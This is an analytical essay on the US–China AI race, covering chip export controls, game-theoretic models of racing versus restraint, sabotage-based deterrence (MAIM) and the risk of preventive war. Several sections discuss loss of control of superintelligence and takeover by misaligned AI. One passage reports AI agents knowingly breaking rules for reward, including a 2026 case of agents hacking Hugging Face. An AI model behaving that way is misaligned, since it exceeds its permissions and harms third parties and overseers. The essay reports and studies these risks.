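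Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, helps quantify the disagreement. It projects how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies, counting the computing power those companies rent. In the permissive case, Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers. In the strict case, Washington enforces its limits on rental and smuggling and stops H200 sales.

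| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the larger gap in both columns. But Huang claims that strict controls cause the fast growth and that sales would prevent it. If he is completely right, strict controls with fast growth should be compared with permissive sales with slow growth, and the gap is five times in both cases. Strict controls would still give the larger gap in 2027, at 12 times compared with 7. On these figures, the case for selling chips has to rest on the revenue and leverage that sales bring.

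It is hard to tell whether chip sales give the United States leverage over China until it tries to use it. It tried in July 2025, when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to resume. China did allow more rare earth exports, but it soon discouraged companies from buying the chip. Huang's argument would be stronger if China made a lasting concession to keep American chips, or if Chinese developers kept using CUDA once Huawei's chips were plentiful. If they switched as soon as they could, the sales would only have delayed their move to Chinese chips.

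## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Supporters of chip controls and of chip sales both want the United States to win. A third group thinks a state that races for superintelligence harms itself, even if it is likely to come first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument by accepting the premises of people who favour racing and working out what else follows from them. They object only to a race for superintelligence, and think the United States can try to stay ahead in technology generally without entering one.

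### What follows if superintelligence is decisive

The case for racing needs two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which against a nuclear power means being able to prevent nuclear retaliation. Without that advantage, there is no prize for getting there first. The second is that states understand the advantage, act rationally and put their own survival first. Otherwise, a state has no reason to fear that a rival will race.

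If both hold, China must see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and it has a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide the project, but its power use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away. Or China might hold back because it expected to win the race itself. That would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety, and Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead so that it has that time. Chinese espionage would erase the American lead if it succeeded and give China more reason to attack if it failed.

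The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that the first assumption makes it both worse and more likely. A system that can defeat any army can also defeat the army of the state that built it. And the first superintelligence could overpower rivals with advanced AI only if it improved too fast for them to catch up or intervene. That would leave little time to develop new controls, and the old ones may not work on a far more capable system. Their claim about severity is hard to dispute. Fast improvement would also make control harder, but a system could improve quickly and still follow instructions.

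The third danger is to American democracy. Whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could use it to seize power at home, a risk that critics also see in Aschenbrenner's plan. Katzke and Futerman think a safe superintelligence would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier can refuse an illegal order. Somebody would have to work out those principles, preferably in public, but a racing project would be hurried and secret.

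### What the later papers add

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) extends the argument from superintelligence to AGI. It defines a state as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to speed up its own development and reach AGI first. The paper concentrates on proponents' common reply that faster progress also helps alignment research, because researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants.

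Their first answer is that alignment would prevent only one of the five catastrophes they consider, a takeover by misaligned AI. People could still use aligned AGI to seize power, and states could still start a war to prevent a rival from getting it. A series of smaller shocks could wear down a society until it collapsed. People could also gradually hand over power to AI systems, because anyone who refused would lose out to competitors. Governments would have to deal with these dangers through laws, institutions and agreements, which take time however good the models are.

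They also doubt that speed helps alignment research itself. If development runs twice as fast, each generation of models is in use for half as long, so researchers can do less safety work with it. A faster industry might hire more safety researchers to make up for this, but competition gives it a reason to put them on other work. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps every developer from stopping. This is why Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the rival more likely to race too, by convincing it that it has no choice.

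Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum updated the case in October 2026. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the earlier paper, so the new one is not independent support for it. They warn of three dangers: being overtaken, war and loss of control. Being overtaken matters most to a country that is already ahead. If China is not yet trying hard to build superintelligence, an American race could provoke it into a contest that the United States might lose.

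Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that tests of its abilities are unreliable. Two states could therefore enter a crisis both expecting to win a war, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A state falling behind might also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision.

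Their evidence on control includes cases of AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward. In one case, in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such cases show that current training does not reliably make AI systems obey, but they are still a long way from a system that nobody can shut down.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of the risk of war. She argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell how close their rivals are and may miscalculate. In her view, getting through that period faster could make the world more stable, and restraint would prolong it. But a race would also give governments less time to find out what their rivals had, and the danger of losing control of AGI at the end of the race would remain.

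### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many people accept that a race is dangerous but think states cannot avoid it. They usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the states are in a trust dilemma, in which racing is best only if the rival races. The table shows what one state gets in each game, where higher numbers are better. The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the others come from Katzke and Futerman.

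| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 10 |
| It races and the rival does not | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a state a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. In the trust dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that stopped alone would fall from 1 to 0.

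"If we don't build it, they will" is a reason to race in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Which one the states are in depends on what a state would do if it were sure that its rival had stopped. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, challenges the common claim that developers would like to stop but can't. It points out that this claim treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. A government that would really stop if its rival stopped is in a trust dilemma.

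A hypothetical example shows how a rising chance of catastrophe turns one game into the other. Suppose that, to each state, winning the race is worth 100, staying level with its rival 60, living under a rival that has won 10, and a catastrophe 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is the same whether one state races or both do.

| Outcome for one state | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
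|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races and the rival does not | 100 | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Both race | 55 | 49.5 | 27.5 | 11 |
| The rival races and it does not | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

At a risk of 10%, this is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing against a restrained rival is worth 90 and matching its restraint is worth 60. It stops being one when the risk passes 40%, because racing alone is then worth less than 60. The value of winning matters as much as the risk. If winning were worth 70 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 14%.

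Even in a trust dilemma, a state will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In the invented example, it needs to be at least 69% sure if the risk of catastrophe is 50%, but only 18% sure if the risk is 80%. With the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose, it needs to be only 11% sure. They conclude that checks on a rival's compliance could be far from perfect and still be enough.

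In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. Katzke and Futerman concede that the United States would then build superintelligence. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build it, and few verification methods could provide that much confidence.

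Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the prisoner's dilemma in the first table. They lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because AGI may not bring dominance. Since restraint against a restrained rival also gives 3, they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing against a racing rival still gives 1 instead of 0, so a state never does worse by racing and sometimes does better. A state with any doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore race. The paper's own argument justifies lowering the payoff for racing alone below 3, since a state that races alone can also cause a catastrophe. Any such cut would produce a trust dilemma.

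### RAND's models

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive the condition that separates the two games. In their RAND model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and it is certain that exactly one of them will develop AGI. Restraint in this model therefore means building AGI more slowly and carefully, whereas for Katzke and Futerman it means not building superintelligence at all.

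The first country gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country at the baseline pace has a chance *x*, less than half, of beating an accelerating rival. When both go at the same pace, each has an even chance. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose that accelerating raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%. It will then accelerate unless the shared cost is more than 30% of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If the cost is higher than that, mutual restraint is stable, as in the trust dilemma.

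In this model, a country whose rival accelerates always does best to accelerate too, because one racer is enough to expose both to the full danger. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among those that later work could change. If a second racer added enough danger, a country might do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to do so.

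Abraham and colleagues also model the race as a series of rounds. In each round there is a chance *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress and play again. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when:

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

*C* is what a country earns in a round when both countries hold back, and *F* is what it earns by accelerating alone. If AGI is far off, *p* is close to 1 and the left side is close to zero. Restraint then lasts as long as it earns more in the meantime than accelerating does. If AGI is close, these earnings hardly matter and the result depends on the one-round condition.

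Restraint is easier to maintain if countries can react to each other. Both could hold back under the threat that if either accelerates, both will accelerate for good. When AGI is far off, this threat works as long as both countries gain more per round from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration, even if each would gain the most by accelerating alone. But each country has to be able to detect that the other has accelerated, and the threat weakens as AGI approaches because few rounds are left in which to carry it out. A bargain is therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems distant, but governments also feel the least need for one then.

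*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, analyzes a series of games, eventually adding dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for states to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the harm occurs only when AGI arrives. Cooperation in both models depends on dangers that the countries share, so a government can't use either model to decide whether to race until it has judged how large those dangers are.

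### If leaders disagree about the danger

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Leaders who do so have little reason to race for it, and the repeated loosening of American chip controls suggests that Washington has not consistently tried to race. The argument against racing is less likely to persuade a leader who believes superintelligence would bring a military advantage but does not believe it is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well informed about the military advantage, but a leader can know about it without believing that control of superintelligence will fail.

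Other leaders may believe in the danger and accept it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the invented example, racing would be rational for a state that saw a 10% risk. *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that leaders might consider the loss of sovereignty worse than mutual destruction. If living under a victorious rival were worth −100 instead of 10, a state facing a 50% risk of catastrophe would need to be 83% sure of its rival's restraint, up from 69%. It would still be in a trust dilemma, but a much harder one to solve.

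The two sides may also judge the risk differently, which Abraham and colleagues exclude by assuming shared beliefs. Suppose that in the invented example the United States puts the risk at 10% and China at 50%. The United States races whatever China does. China would have preferred that both hold back, but it races too once it knows what the United States believes. One optimistic government is enough to start the race, so each side has to persuade the other of the danger as well as of its own good faith.

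Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment research, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But safety research also makes racing more attractive. If it cut the risk in the invented example from 50% to 20%, racing against a restrained rival would be worth 80, more than the 60 from mutual restraint, and the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. States that were already racing would each gain, from 27.5 to 44, but states that had been holding back would fall from 60 to 44 if they began to race.

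Third parties make restraint harder still. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Suppose a state will hold back only if it is at least 69% sure that nobody else will race, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all the rivals hold back is about 73% if there are three of them but 66% if there are four, so a fourth rival would be enough to make the state race.

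For now, the cost of compute keeps the number of serious competitors small. Katzke and Futerman expect that only rich states with control over chips and data centres could build the first superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore delay superintelligence by some years, but it could not prevent superintelligence permanently unless other countries joined.

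*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a policy that does not require rivals to agree about the danger. To avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. A government could start on this alone and would benefit even if AGI came late. But better defences would not be enough if superintelligence could defeat any army, as Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument.

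## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage, and the risk of war

A state that does not trust its rival's promises might still stop the rival by sabotaging its machines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a policy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI before he moved to Meta. They reject a hands-off policy, a voluntary halt and a government project to monopolise superintelligence. They argue that a halt would fail because the abilities that would trigger it are ones that armed forces want. They also argue that a monopoly project would be easy to spot by satellite, and that China would respond before it succeeded.

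They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. The paper presents this both as a prediction about the United States and China and as advice to them, and the prediction could be right even if the advice is bad.

### What would trigger sabotage

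When one state is about to get far ahead in AI, its rivals have a reason to sabotage its project. The state can dominate them if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control.

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing research at 100 times human speed, which would equal a million researchers. Even if bottlenecks held the overall speed-up to tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year, and a rival six months behind would trail by five years of progress at today's pace.

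The paper arranges the possible responses on a ladder:

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on the developer's staff, messages and sites |
| Covert sabotage | Steal the model or secretly spoil its training |
| Overt sabotage | Launch cyberattacks that visibly disrupt data centres or their power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

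Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary and want states to stay on the lower steps. They also think defence is nearly hopeless for now. Nobody can reliably protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and would raise the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it afterwards.

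### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. But MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as nuclear deterrence does. It therefore works more like the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, a comparison that *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) also makes. MAIM could also survive a few attacks, whereas one nuclear exchange would mean that nuclear deterrence had failed.

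States would have to work to keep the standoff stable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. They also want governments to keep large data centres far from cities and tell one another how they would respond to particular acts. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to give states some years to work out something better.

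### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Threats of sabotage work only on an opponent that is rational and has something to lose. For terrorists and small pariah states, the paper relies on nonproliferation, which means keeping them from getting the chips and models they would need. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, by licensing resales, sending inspectors and requiring chips to report their location. Developers would guard their model weights and train models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also screen customers, much as companies that make DNA to order check for known pathogens.

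The third part of the strategy, competitiveness, covers ways to benefit from AI without seeking a monopoly. It includes making advanced chips at home in case Taiwan's factories become unavailable, buying AI-enabled weapons, and making it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. Governments would also write laws for AI agents and soften the effects of automation on workers.

These policies interfere with one another. Security that keeps terrorists from stealing a model also hampers the foreign spies on whom deterrence relies. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want developers to reach security level 5, the highest in RAND's scheme. Below that level, rivals could see what a project was doing and disrupt it without missiles, but they could also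 steal the model.

### Could a rival see the danger coming?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can observe their rivals' progress well enough for deterrence to work, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Satellites can find data centres, but much of AI progress comes from algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come faster than an intelligence service can report it, and at any of a dozen or more developers. A spy close enough to judge a rival's progress can also steal its research, so the rival has a strong reason to keep spies out.

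Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or might miss a new kind of model until too late. An invented example shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting a secret bid in any year. Intelligence services catch 90% of real bids but raise an alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would then be right. In ten years without any bid, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 65%.

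Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad intelligence is a danger of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that governments would spy, prepare cyberattacks and misread one another anyway, so they should agree on limited responses and let inspectors in. This reply is fair if the preparations are inevitable, but if they aren't, a doctrine that requires each side to prepare to attack makes every false alarm more dangerous. The reply also relies on inspections that neither government has accepted.

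### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as hard to mistake as a nuclear attack. A country can approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. They call this the "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable line, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. A small act of sabotage could also warn a rival that it was going too far, before anyone resorted to missiles.

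The comparison with the power grid is limited because everyone can see a blackout, while the share of research done by AI can rise from half to nine-tenths without a visible break. Because Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion as fully autonomous, a developer could also avoid crossing the line by having a few employees approve the AI's experiments. A stricter line would have to depend on how much people actually contribute, which an outsider could hardly measure without access to the company.

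Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so the line would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. They add that if a recursion is too close to superintelligence, inspections could support an earlier line.

### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Abecassis also argues that losing a project would not be a severe enough penalty to deter a determined state. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the related point that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or keeps going and suffers sabotage, so it may as well keep going.

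Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 5. If sabotage would make the state lose only what it spent on the project, the state should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is more than 95% likely to succeed. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters much better because retaliation would destroy far more than the attacker stood to gain.

A 95% chance of success looks optimistic. Developers can rebuild destroyed data centres elsewhere or move training to other sites. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a narrower attack that would disable only the few huge sites a frontier project needs. But even a limited attack could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the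 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney adds that the United States might be unable to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a conventional warhead.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would help even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and it might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. If it fortified its sites and refused inspections, others would know what it intended and could consider what the essay calls "sober next steps".

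They also believe that a state expecting all this would probably not race regardless of the consequences. But most of their reply describes ways to slow a racing state, which is a much weaker result than deterring it. The slowed project could still build AGI first. The delay would help mainly if governments used it to negotiate or to make AI safer.

### Self-defence or coercion?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that the coercion comes from the state that seeks total dominance and that its rivals are defending themselves. They concede that few governments yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect norms to change and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

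The argument for sabotage is convincing when a project's owner plainly means to dominate. But most frontier developers are companies whose models also write software and answer customers' questions, and the same data centre may be used for all of this. A government that bombed such a data centre would be attacking civilian property over something its owner might do later. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have argued for decades over how far that right extends to attacks that have not happened yet.

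### Delaney's 25%

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, assuming that the United States is ahead and China has to decide whether to sabotage it. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. China might not expect this, because some influential people there doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and nuclear weapons might protect the country anyway. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it acts. Its leaders might hold back because they fear escalation or count on catching up by stealing the model. If China acts, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down, since most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world.

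0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%

Delaney says he treats the three claims as "largely independent", but he doesn't need to. He defines the second probability on the condition that the first claim is true, and the third on the condition that the first two are, so the probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the claims influence one another.

Independence matters if his figures don't fully take those conditions into account. He notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard. Suppose that, once China fears for its power, it has an 80% chance of acting against an American government that would yield and a 30% chance against one that would not. If there is a 60% chance that the American government would yield, China still acts 60% of the time, but mostly against governments that would yield, so the result rises to 34%. China may instead feel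 most threatened by a government set on winning, which is also the least likely to yield. If the chance of China acting is 50% against a government that would yield and 75% against one that would not, China again acts 60% of the time, but the result falls to 21%. If all three figures ignored the conditions, the true probability could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Delaney also misdescribes the 25% figure, which affects the result more. He counts the second claim as true only if China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months, then describes the 25% as the chance of such a delay. On his own numbers that chance is 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and 25% is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also backs down. The remaining 17% covers cases in which the attacks cause the delay but the United States refuses to yield, including those that could lead to a major war.

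The calculation also leaves out pure deterrence, in which the United States holds back because it expects sabotage and China never has to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility but doesn't estimate its probability. His 25% is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the chance that sabotage would happen and succeed.

### How likely is war?

To show how far frightened leaders may go, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

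In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude from three scenarios that AGI is unlikely to cause a preventive war. A related RAND paper, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes at length in *Import AI 430*, lists four variables that the decision to start such a war depends on: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

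A crude formula shows how the variables interact. A state attacks if

*D* × *q* × *r* > *C*

A state gains from attacking if *q* × *r* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *D* is the harm it would suffer if a stronger rival turned on it, *r* is the chance that the rival would do so, *q* is the chance that an attack prevents the rival's rise, and *C* is what the state would lose by attacking, including through retaliation. Let *D* be 100 and *r* 50%. A missile strike with a 30% chance of success then prevents an expected harm of 15. If the risk of war makes *C* 40, the state holds back. Covert sabotage with only a 10% chance of success prevents an expected harm of 5, and a state would choose it if *C* were 2. Burdette and Demelash could therefore be right that war is unlikely, and Hendrycks right that sabotage would be common. Sabotage could still lead to war if the victim treated it as an act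 of war.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This suggests that the leader might attack a rival that was about to catch up. By then the leader would know what AGI could do and might have new weapons. Most of the argument about MAIM is instead about China attacking a leading United States.

The RAND paper puts the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect those advantages to come quickly and last. Clark warns that people who advise governments could make leaders more willing to attack by teaching them how powerful AI may become. Yet MAIM depends on leaders believing that AI may become this powerful, and Delaney lists raising China's concern about superintelligence as one step MAIM's supporters could take.

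Some game-theoretic models predict worse outcomes from sabotage short of war. In the first of the models that Root built for RAND, the two countries' economies would grow most if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is that both sabotage each other. Adding wonder weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Hendrycks and colleagues hope instead that the threat of sabotage will keep both sides from racing and that actual sabotage will be rare. A steady exchange of attacks would slow both countries and give each new reasons to fear the other.

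### The fear of being trampled

A rival may fear the American AI project even if AI could never overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent. The worst it might fear is that the United States would use an AI-enabled advantage to threaten the rival's survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling". A government with that fear might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop the project.

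The project could alarm China even if a private company ran it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program learned to play the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power. So a promise from the company alone would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

The fear depends on three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to trample others. If a Chinese leader thought each of these was 50% likely, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of being trampled would be 12.5%. If American assurances cut the third probability to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%. Patell and Guest similarly argue, without the numbers, that a rival unsure about the first two beliefs does not need perfect reassurance about the third.

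### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps wants the uncertain years before AGI to be short. In her collection with colleagues, she compares them to the early nuclear age. Between 1945 and 1962, she writes, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went from crisis to crisis in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

She also expects AGI to help. Leaders could use it to predict how a rival would react to a blockade or what sanctions would do to both economies. Each country would run its own system, but they could agree on how to test and compare forecasts. Even partial agreement about the likely results of a move might prevent a misunderstanding.

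Kreps assumes that governments can watch one another's progress to some extent, for example through published test results and the size of training runs. Much of the benefit she describes comes from this openness, which a slower race could have too. She admits that a government that opens up may lose ground to one that does not. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long period of uncertainty to shorten. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, expects AI to do almost all valuable computer work by the end of 2027. On his timetable that period would already be short, and he fears that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent would strike first.

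### Resilience whatever happens

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three groups. A state can make the attack less likely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something better than attacking. In the formula above, these lower *q*, raise *C* and lower *r*, respectively. The threat of retaliation is the least reliable of the three against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

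The AGI Rideout strategy, which Mueller later developed with David Frelinger at RAND, concentrates on the first. It draws on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. It aims to deter a war over AI without interrupting American progress, and to leave leaders as many options as possible however AGI turns out. RAND suggests that a country that loses the race to AGI could still pull ahead in the longer competition if it is modestly more resilient to disruption caused by AI.

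The RAND paper on preventive attack recommends spreading AI development over hardened and redundant sites, so that no single strike can stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, want projects to stay vulnerable, because a state that fortifies its data centres looks as if it is preparing a bid for dominance. Either policy could reduce the chance of war once it was in place. Moving from vulnerable sites to hardened ones is risky, however, because new underground sites would take years to build and a frightened rival would know that it was losing its chance to attack. Backup capacity and better repair are less provocative because they also protect ordinary services.

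### Restraint with assurances

Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" combines resilience with promises. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also gather better intelligence, share information on dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, good at some things years before others. If so, governments would not face a single moment when they had to choose between attacking and submitting. Sudden recursive self-improvement would strain his plan much more, though he thinks resilience would absorb some of the shock.

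A promise not to attack would not settle how else the stronger side might use its power. Patell and Guest therefore look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to dominate others. It could make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, or change who in the government has authority over the most powerful systems.

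Patell and Guest acknowledge several problems with such promises. The embarrassment of breaking one may look like a large penalty today, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer care. An aggressive government could make the same promises as a restrained one and wait until it had the advantage. Even a sincere promise binds only the people who made it. Presidents leave office, and power may change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest also consider more speculative measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible, whoever was in charge. One is to put protections in a rival's hands before the advantage exists, so that the rival would not have to rely on American goodwill afterwards.

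## Would being first bring lasting dominance?

Keeping a lead, threatening sabotage and promising restraint all matter most if the leader in AI could dominate its rivals. Mazarr quotes Hendrycks and colleagues, who write that the only state with superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

A short lead would bring lasting dominance only if it grew, the leader turned its better AI into military power before rivals could respond, and rivals failed to copy it. Against a nuclear-armed state, the leader would also have to overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation.

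### Does a small lead grow?

A lead would grow quickly if each improvement in AI brought the next one sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which progress would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", where it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. Automating AI research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

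Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, *b* is how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and *c* is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. Algorithms are better if they let developers reach the same level of capability with less compute.

The paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled annually, so *a* is about 1. Algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if each one-point gain makes research about 15% more productive, which is enough to produce the next point.

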